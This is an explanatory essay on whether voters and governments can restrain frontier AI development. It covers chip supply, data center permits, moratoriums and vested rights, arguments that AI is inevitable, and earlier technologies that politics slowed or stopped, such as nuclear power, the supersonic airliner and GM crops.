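# Can Democratic Politics Restrain AI Development? Data Center Limits, National Power and What Citizens Can Change

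## How frontier AI is built and which governments can refuse permission

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a few companies develop them, and they do it in data centers, which are warehouse-like buildings full of computer chips and the cooling equipment, power lines and backup generators the chips need. The largest single sites draw around one gigawatt (GW) of electricity, roughly the demand of 800,000 American homes.

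In 2026 many American towns, counties and states restricted data centers. Residents complained about electricity bills, water and noise, and some opponents also wanted to slow AI itself. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would halt data center construction nationwide until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. People disagree about whether such measures can restrain AI development. Many think companies, money and rival countries will keep it going whatever voters decide. Testing that view requires knowing how a frontier model is built and which officials can refuse permission along the way.

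### Chips, owners and developers

A few firms design and make the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, names four leading American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. None of the four manufactures its own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the logic wafers that do the computing and packages them with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. The credit insurer Atradius points out that production also depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

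Supply is tight. In 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and more than 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to continue through 2027.

A few large companies buy most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the computing power used to develop or run AI) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few others could afford to join them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. The site has about 1.1 GW of capacity and computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

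The companies that develop frontier models don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so one developer's data center may be running a competitor's model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, used about 600,000. These figures are rough, and the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

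Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs improve. Running the finished model for users is called inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's total capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, more than any one existing site could supply. A developer of that size has to spread its work across several sites, and therefore across several local jurisdictions.

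### What a data center needs before it can run

A data center in the United States needs approval from several bodies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a four-page handout, divides the job among cities and counties, state agencies, utilities and, in some cases, federal agencies. Nationally, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) finds that state and local governments typically decide where data centers can be built. The last column of the table follows Utah's rules where they apply, and other states differ in the details.

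| What the project needs | Who decides | Where the public has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | City or county | Planning commission hearing if the project needs a change of zoning; generally none if it fits the existing rules |
| Building and fire permits | Local building and fire officials | No formal comment process |
| Water | Local water provider; a state agency if the project seeks its own water rights | 20-day protest period on water-right applications |
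| Air permit for generators | State or local environmental agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | At least 30 days of public comment |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator; the state utility commission reviews some large contracts | A public docket for those contracts, with no required comment period for each project |
| Tax terms | State legislature, sometimes with local governments | Ordinary lawmaking |
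| Chips | The buyer and the chip company; the federal government controls exports | None |

Zoning is a city or county's strongest power over a data center, but how strong it is depends on whether the developer needs a rezoning. If the existing rules already allow a data center on the site, planners check the application against those rules, and officials have little room to refuse it. If the developer needs a rezoning, the local government has to change its own law, and it can decline to. Local powers also vary by state. WilmerHale notes that Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority applies its own land-use standards inside its project areas instead of the county's.

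Air permits matter most when a developer generates its own power. Data centers typically keep diesel generators for blackouts, and because these seldom run, they usually count as minor sources of pollution or need no permit at all. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, but its environmental agency listed only 184 construction permits for their emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some developers prefer to power a site around the clock with gas turbines because building them can be faster than arranging a grid supply, but a large power plant needs a permit before construction and may fall under the stricter rules for major polluters. In Utah, air monitoring at the site before construction can add about a year. Federal law sets the framework, but state and local agencies issue most of the permits.

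Connecting a data center to the grid requires a study of whether the lines can carry the new load. The local utility usually does this study for smaller data centers. Sites that draw several hundred megawatts typically connect to the high-voltage transmission system, where the transmission provider generally does it.

States have historically regulated these connections, but the boundary between state and federal authority is now moving. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify rules that made no specific provision for large customers. FERC had never before asserted jurisdiction over connecting retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. But in October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, the operator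 whose region includes Virginia, to curtail large customers that lack matching new generation. It found, among other problems, that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM has since proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

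Otherwise the federal government plays a small part in siting data centers. A project may need federal approval if it involves a nuclear plant, an interstate gas pipeline, federal land or construction in certain wetlands, but most data centers involve none of these. Hunter (2026) points out in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that the permitting law President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 therefore leaves most decisions about data centers to states and localities.

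States can also use taxes to influence data center construction without refusing permission. Thirty-eight states offer data centers some form of tax incentive, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Withdrawing the incentive makes a site more expensive, but the developer can still choose to build there.

### Bans, moratoriums, permit freezes and conditions

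A ban forbids data centers, or those above a certain size, with no end date. A moratorium is a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving applications, usually while a government writes new rules. A moratorium can lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. *Bans and Moratoriums*, published by the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the rapid buildout, presents Groton as an example for other towns.

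In a permit freeze, a state stops issuing one approval that projects need, such as an air permit or a grid connection. New York's governor did this in July 2026 for certain environmental permits. A condition lets a project go ahead if it meets certain terms. Ohio, for example, requires data centers to pay for 85% of the power they subscribe to, whether they use it or not, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating State Legislation for Building and Operating Data Centers*.

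Courts limit how long a moratorium may last and the purposes it may serve. The New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), a guide for local governments based on decades of the state's cases, reports that judges there have upheld pauses of six months and a year but struck down pauses of around five years, in one case even though the town could document progress on its new rules. Judges also expect a fixed end date and proper procedure. One year is the most common length among the 126 data center moratoriums in a database that Hunter describes.

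A moratorium's purpose matters as much as its length. A New York appeals court threw out the village of Tarrytown's moratorium on cellular towers because officials had acted on public opposition and unsubstantiated health fears, with no land-use planning purpose. By that reasoning, a town that paused data centers purely out of alarm about AI would have a weak case. It would have a much better one if it needed a year to write rules on noise and water, even if the pause stopped the same buildings.

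Owners who already have a permit can usually finish their project as approved, even if the rules later become stricter. Lawyers call this a vested right. Lovelady (2014), in *Vested Rights*, a memo for North Carolina legislators, explains it as fairness to owners who spent money in good faith because the government had told them they could build.

States differ on when a vested right begins. In most, according to the legal text *Chapter 20 Vested Rights*, the owner needs at least a building permit and must then have done substantial construction or otherwise relied on the permit. In others, a complete application can be enough. North Carolina's courts do not count money spent preparing the application. In New York, a landowner spent more than $850,000 on a waste incinerator project during a moratorium but acquired no right to run it.

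The date can matter a great deal to a data center developer, who often pays for land, engineering and work with the utility long before construction starts, according to another law firm's alert, Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* (2026). One company is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, arguing that it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project in reliance on a county zoning permit. Applications still under review are more exposed. Oldham County, Kentucky, removed a clause from its draft moratorium that would have exempted them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). New restrictions therefore fall mainly on projects that have not broken ground, so any effect on the supply of compute is delayed.

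Vested rights cover only what officials approved, so a developer with a secure zoning permit may still lack a state air permit. In North Carolina, a new state or federal law can also override rights based on an approved site plan. It is less clear how far vested rights protect a developer against a statewide permit freeze. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists this among the unsettled questions about the governor's order.

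Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rules. West Virginia, for instance, has forbidden its counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centers "in any way", as The Regulatory Review reports.

All of these powers concern land, electricity, water and air, and no local authority approves AI models. A county board can ask how far a building stands from the nearest house, how loud its fans are and where its water comes from. It has no say over what the chips inside will compute. Its approval could hardly settle that anyway, because the owner can rent out the same chips for training one month and inference the next, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

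## The claim that AI development is beyond political control

The testable version of the claim is that even if most voters in a democracy want frontier AI restrained, no measure they could realistically win would make much difference to how capable frontier models become or how soon. People who believe this can accept that towns successfully block data centers but deny that doing so affects AI development.

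Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the claim in about its strongest form in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that any barriers people put in its way "will only delay the inevitable". Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, disagrees in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. Krueger argues that AI development "isn't a force of nature" but an investment of trillions of dollars in chips, and that governments can stop it by controlling the chips.

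The two positions are closer than they sound. Barnett and colleagues allow that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that anyone can forgo it permanently, at least when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. A voter who would be content to delay some capability by ten years could agree with them.

### What "restrain" can mean

A policy can stop an activity, slow it, steer it into another form or move it somewhere else, and often does only one of these. The permanent ban in Groton, Connecticut, stopped large data centers there, but it doesn't slow a developer who can build in the next town. New York's one-year pause slows the largest projects but won't stop them if it lapses on schedule.

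Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has chosen to steer data center development through his GRID Standards, which offer faster permits and tax incentives to developers who accept terms on power supply, labor and community benefits. Depp (2026) criticizes the standards in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*. If the offer works, Pennsylvania will get data centers that meet these terms and may get them sooner.

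When people call local opposition futile, they usually mean that it only moves a project elsewhere. Moving a project forty miles away is a complete success for a resident who objects to the noise of cooling fans, but it achieves nothing for one who objects to AI.

It also matters whether the policy applies to building data centers, developing models or using them. A county moratorium blocks construction, but a developer can still train models on chips it rents elsewhere. Krueger's proposal would stall development but let companies keep building data centers and selling approved models. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. Governments would also have to replace existing chips. Rules on use can leave both construction and development unaffected. A state law forbidding AI systems to prescribe medicine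 without a doctor, for example, would not reduce the number of chips used for training.

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. This bill is separate from Sanders's bill to halt data center construction, which would leave all existing chips running. The superintelligence ban would not by itself stop companies from building data centers near people's homes.

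The debate over inevitability is mainly about whether anyone can stop AI development, but most of what a democracy could plausibly do is slow or steer it.

### The argument in five premises

People who call AI inevitable seldom set out all their reasons in order. Put together, the reasons come to five:

1. The incentives to develop frontier models are very strong.
2. What one place forbids, another will host.
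3. Fewer data centers would not slow frontier models much.
4. If one developer or country held back, rivals would take its place.
5. No government large enough to matter will act.

Refuting one of these premises may not refute the conclusion. Refusing land or permits slows frontier models only if the project isn't built elsewhere and the missing compute matters, so premises 2 and 3 must both be false. A company that slows down voluntarily achieves something only if premise 4 is false. A national law works only if premise 5 is false and foreign rivals don't make up the difference.

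Barnett and colleagues point to the incentives to develop AI. They argue that a machine could in principle do any task, so AI promises to raise productivity almost everywhere, and a nation that abstained would quickly fall behind. Aziz Huq, in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), cites an estimate that American investment in AI will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.63% of the country's output each year.

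Huq also describes how the incentives could weaken. The developers have borrowed heavily and need enormous sales to repay their debts, and investors may lose confidence before the profits arrive. If premise 1 is false, restraining development takes little political force. A tax or a rise in electricity prices might be enough, and a crash could restrain development without a new law. Huq doubts that a crash would settle the matter, though, because the firms would almost certainly ask the government for a rescue. Politicians would then have to decide whether to grant one, and on what terms.

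Depp states premise 2 as "The facility simply goes elsewhere". If that is wrong, enough local refusals would leave the country with less computing capacity than it would otherwise have had. Depp partly allows for this by including abandonment of the project in a list of what a developer might do when power becomes expensive or slow to arrive.

In the Washington Examiner's *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute calls AI data centers "preordained at this point". Yet Frazier warns that Congress and the states could delay them for years and asks the courts to stop states from opting out, which would be unnecessary if the data centers were preordained. Frazier also argues that most of them cannot be built abroad because adversaries would attack them there. If Frazier is right about that danger, projects can move between states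 but not easily out of the country, and premise 2 holds only while enough states remain willing to host them.

Premise 3 concerns the link between data centers and AI models. If it is false, a county's control over land gives it some control over AI, whatever its board intended. Krueger, who wants a halt, partly accepts the premise and writes that a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough".

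Some evidence against premise 3 comes from people who believe AI development is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They offer this as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites are in place. But if GPT-4 could not have been trained until that compute was available, then anyone able to restrict the compute could have delayed the model. The length of the delay would depend on how much compute the restriction removed and how fast algorithmic progress (better methods that need less compute) made up the loss.

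Engineers and executives apply Premise 4 to themselves more often than the other premises. According to this premise, a developer who holds back bears all the disadvantages of doing so and changes little else. If it is false, a single large company or country could slow frontier AI development alone. Competition between companies needs a different remedy from competition between countries. A national government can bind all the companies within its borders at once, so that none loses ground to the others by complying, but it cannot bind a company in another country.

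That makes premise 5 the most important for anyone who wants to restrain AI through politics. If a large national government did act, developers would have no other state to move to and no domestic rival to fear. Only the argument about foreign competitors would remain. Premise 5 also relies on premise 4, since officials who refuse to act tend to cite rivalry. When asked about slowing AI down in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins with AI wins".

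### Three explanations of why politics would fail

People who accept all five premises can still disagree about why they are true, and what might change the outcome depends on which explanation is right.

One explanation is that technology follows a logic of its own. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the drive toward whatever method works best. He thought people still make choices, but under pressure to be efficient. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined such ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He wrote that people could also lose control in a less orderly way, by adopting one invention after another and drifting on the unintended consequences.

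Barnett and colleagues hold a modern version of this view. They think technologies form a tree, each depending on earlier ones, that people discover rather than design. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminum. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

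Such cases show that blocking one inventor rarely blocks an invention, but they reveal much less about blocking all the inventors, because no government was trying to prevent the telephone. The telephone was also cheap to attempt, whereas few companies could pay for a site like Amazon's in Indiana. When an invention takes that much capital, a government can find the possible inventors because there are so few.

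Barnett and colleagues anticipate the obvious counterexamples. They argue that Americans nearly gave up on nuclear power only because coal, gas and oil did the same work for about the same price. They also argue that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so its absence after one generation is little evidence against their claim. These replies narrow the claim considerably, to a prediction about technologies that have no close substitute and give an advantage quickly.

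Historians who study inventions up close tend to reject the idea that technology follows a fixed course. They find rival plans, dead ends, and early bicycle makers who didn't know what the bicycle would eventually look like. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the dispute in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. He observed that scholars who look closely usually find choice, while those who look across centuries usually find a pattern, and he thinks each group may be right at its own scale. People can correctly observe a pattern without knowing its cause, as when they see that tides follow the Moon, but the pattern still needs an explanation.

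Dafoe's own explanation, in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, is competition. An older saying holds that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group may ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the first must eventually follow or lose resources to its rival. This explanation requires only rivals and a real advantage, and doesn't depend on technology having a will.

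Dafoe relies on the example of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In Dafoe's telling, the regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill died out. That lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had remade itself on Western lines. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as the West let it. The example can also be read more hopefully, because anyone hoping to slow AI would settle for a small fraction of two centuries. However, Japan was separated from other countries by ocean, while AI developers in different countries watch one another constantly.

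Competition can influence governments even when nobody attacks. Dafoe draws an analogy with aviation, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from crashes. Governments similarly imagine falling behind and act to prevent it, which is why a warning about China can change American policy in peacetime. But Dafoe also says that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, which could reduce the pressure on them.

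The last and simplest explanation is that politicians could act but won't. Events in September 2026 fit it well, as Stanciuc recounts in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Trump dismissed the people raising such concerns as "negative forces".

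According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), Trump then posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about AI but found it odd that the companies were begging for regulation, and he compared the request to a Trojan horse. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted decisive action to slow the pace. Three leading developers had asked for a slower pace, and Trump and Jeffries gave opposite answers, which looks like an ordinary political dispute that one side was winning.

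If technology follows its own logic, no election will help. If competition drives development, voters need an agreement or a law that binds all the competitors. If the obstacle is the people in office, voters can replace them. Huq seems to hold this last view of the federal government, writing that opponents of the buildout are blocked from national action "for now" and should work toward it through states and localities.

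The executives' statements mix these explanations. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay that, as Quartz reported, called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Eight months later he asked for a slowdown. The two positions are compatible if powerful AI is certain to arrive but the date is not fixed. Parks reports in *OpenAI leaders urge guardrails so humans 'remain in control'* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders took a similar line in November. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI may become relative to people, which implies that they think AI development can be limited.

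### Acting before the effects are known

Even a willing government has a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built the factories, customers rely on the product, and changing course is slow and expensive.

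In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that it is very hard to foresee a technology's direct effects, let alone its indirect ones, and that money and expertise accumulate around whatever people built first. American cities, for example, spread out to suit the car, and it is now hard to give them dense, walkable centers. Dafoe therefore suggests asking, before any large investment in infrastructure, whether it will make another path harder to choose later. But Dafoe also thinks that people overstate how often early choices lock a society in, because some technologies were more practical than their competitors and would probably have won anyway.

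Data center law has the same difficulty on a small scale. A county can often reject a data center before construction, but residents can only argue from forecasts of noise and electricity bills. By the time the building is running and they can measure the noise, the owner has a vested right.

A moratorium is one way to respond, because it postpones the commitment while officials learn more. Depp objects that a pause doesn't reveal which projects are genuine, which can cover their costs or which sites have power to spare. Developers and regulators find these things out by building, charging prices and correcting mistakes. The objection is fair against a county that only waits, but weaker against one that spends the year studying its water supply and writing noise rules, or that watches what happens where construction continues.

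Governments may not be able to learn by trial and error with frontier models. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as ABC News reported. Trump says such things won't happen. A government that waits for proof will get it too late to use if Coxon is right, while one that acts now will give up benefits for nothing if Trump is right. Control is still possible under Collingridge's dilemma, but the case for it is most open to dispute when control would be easiest.

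Steering technology has the same problem of foresight. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. Dafoe's favorite example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. Dafoe thinks the idea is important but hard to carry out, because someone has to find two workable paths and then predict where each leads.

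### Objections to the word "inevitable"

Calling something inevitable can hide the fact that somebody is choosing it. The historian Leo Marx wrote in 2010 that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," a line Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that current talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, lends the technology "a sense of agency and momentum" and makes its present course look unavoidable.

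AI development does consist of human choices, so people could choose differently. Whether they would, and under what rules, is a separate question. Many free choices can add up to a predictable result. Every driver chooses when to leave work, for example, but rush hour still comes at five. Dafoe also warns that efforts to change a social system sometimes meet resistance as strong as the efforts themselves.

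Another objection is that the claim suits the people who make it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published their essay through their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable, and they end the essay with "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns that accepting the course that large technology companies promote as "inevitable" would disenfranchise much of the public.

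But the claim could still be correct even though Mechanize profits from it. The company's interest is a reason to check its evidence, not to believe the opposite. People's motives are open to suspicion on every side of this debate, so an interest can't be enough to refute a position. Critics distrust developers who call AI unstoppable, Vance distrusts developers who ask the government to slow them down, and Krueger runs an organization whose name asserts that AI is avoidable.

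The more serious worry is that the belief makes itself true. Voters who expect nothing to work don't press their representatives, who see no demand and turn to other things. Each developer assumes that no rule is coming and that its rivals will keep going, so it does too. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that if people take AI's pace as predetermined, politics becomes "merely a performance". Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, but have only recently returned to how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable.

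Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will put their energy where the system most resists change. If activists work for ten years on local bans because someone told them that nothing is inevitable, and all the projects move to neighboring areas, that advice may have served them badly.

Beliefs affect some premises of this claim more than others. Rivalry depends largely on what developers and governments expect of one another, and those expectations can change quickly. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. A government's readiness to act also depends on whether officials think voters will reward them for it. But voters' opinions don't change how much compute a frontier model takes to train or how much spare electricity a neighboring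 state has.

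## Earlier technologies that politics slowed, moved or stopped

People can hold back useful technologies, and *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives many examples. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies of "substantial economic value" that have advanced much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

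Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody tried hard to turn the mold into a drug until 1939. And Grace objects to treating a delay as worthless just because it can't last forever.

A list can't show how long restraint lasted or whether politics caused it. Five cases have fuller records.

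### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Recombinant DNA research puts DNA from one organism into another. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone some potentially hazardous experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to proceed safely. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for this research, with the second-strictest of four levels of containment, in densely populated Cambridge.

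Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for June 23, 1976 (GBH, *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026). On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain kinds of experiments (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*, 1976), which it later extended (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its task and focused on public health risks. The council adopted the board's main proposals in early 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* described them as ensuring that the research would survive in the city. The ordinance banned only work that needed the highest level of containment and set stricter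 terms for the rest than the federal guidelines did.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how some scientists and companies then went elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT and in New York, and the chemist Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. In California, Genentech and Cetus chose towns where they expected less regulation.

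But Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, chose Cambridge in 1980 despite its strict rules. A Biogen executive reasoned that Cambridge had already fought over the research, while neighboring towns remained unpredictable. When the city accidentally repealed its ordinance, Biogen alerted it to the mistake. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville and then Boston, where no rules existed and residents packed the hearings, before settling in Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. He warned the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but told him not to worry.

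By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules of their own, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped. One reason, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), is that banks that lend for laboratories and factories care about permits and sewer access ten years ahead. But Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the company might have come anyway. The moratorium delayed some experiments by months and moved a few, and the ordinance steered the industry. These effects came from politics, because neither the universities nor the companies had lost interest in the research.

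### Nuclear power in the United States

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission planned a thousand American nuclear plants by 2000, according to Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline*. By the end of 1982, utilities had canceled 100 reactors, or 45% of all the capacity they had ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) reports 172 GW of cancellations over the industry's whole history, compared with 130 GW for all operating, retired and prospective plants combined.

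The Energy Information Administration asked why. Utilities often gave several reasons for one reactor:

| Reason the utility gave | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half of the 100 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, and the only reason for 5 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, never the only reason |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

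GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) gives a similar list, starting with the sharp fall in demand growth after 1974. Politics looks like a minor cause on these lists, but slow demand also affected fossil-fuel plants, and utilities cancelled only 39 of those, with about a fifth of the capacity. Nuclear plants took longer to build and their final cost was harder to predict, so a utility short of money had more reason to cancel them.

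Regulation made both problems worse. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction, but leaves open whether activists intended that result. Much of the cost that utilities reported therefore had partly political causes.

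Other countries' experience supports this. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) find that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France, while in China they halved. They credit China's stable rules, domestic suppliers and cheap state finance. China had 58 reactors running in 2024 and more than 30 under construction. South Korea's costs fell by about 40% from its first reactor to its latest, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Italy shut all four of its plants by 1990 after a referendum.

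Politics and cost together stopped new reactor construction in the United States for decades, but they didn't stop nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry body's account, reports no new construction starts between 1977 and 2013. But 47 reactors approved earlier came online after 1977, and nuclear output more than tripled between 1980 and 2025. Vested rights could similarly delay the effect of data center limits by letting approved projects proceed.

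The halt is now weakening because demand has returned. In 2025, President Trump set a target of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, and Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract that supports restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the country's worst nuclear accident.

### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the federal government to a supersonic airliner in June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. Supporters warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation without one. Boeing won the contract, and taxpayers covered most of the development cost.

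An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a boom that people on the ground can hear along its whole route. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test public reaction, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with the noise. Opponents of a planned American supersonic airliner also objected to its cost and to possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress refused to continue funding the airliner in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46 against it.

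That stopped the American aircraft. Concorde was already flying by then, so the project did not move abroad. Concorde did badly, as only Air France and British Airways bought it, and they retired it in 2003. The Soviet Union's version carried passengers for less than a year. Congress determined when the American project ended, but the aircraft's cost made the cancellation easier to accept. Boeing did not continue with its own money, and no foreign rival gained anything that made Congress regret its decision.

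American regulators played some part in Concorde's failure too. In 1973 they banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. In 2025 Trump ordered them to lift the ban.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize in 1998 and then approved no other genetically modified crop until 2004, because several member governments had said they would block new approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was unjustified. What European farmers grew hardly changed afterward. In 2015 the EU let each country refuse cultivation of modified crops on its own territory, and 17 of the 28 members did.

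In 2019 European farmers planted about 112,000 hectares of genetically modified crops, out of about 190 million hectares worldwide. Almost all of the European crop was in Spain. Europe had nearly stopped growing these crops while the technology spread across the Americas. Some research also left Europe. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012.

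Cost explains little here, since the seed was for sale and Spanish farmers bought it. But Europeans gave up less than one would think from the planting figures, because the pest that the maize resists does more damage in Spain than farther north, and European livestock still eat large quantities of imported modified soy.

### Fracking in New York

Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals underground to crack rock and release gas. In July 2008 New York's governor ordered a new environmental review of large-scale fracking, and the state issued no permits for it during the review. Many towns used their zoning powers to ban drilling, and the state's highest court upheld two of those bans in 2014. Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban that December, citing health risks, and legislators wrote the ban into law in 2020.

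Annual gas output in neighboring Pennsylvania rose from about 0.2 trillion cubic feet in 2008 to more than 7 trillion in the early 2020s, while New York's fell from about 0.05 trillion to 0.01 trillion. New York still generates close to half its electricity from gas, much of it piped in from Pennsylvania.

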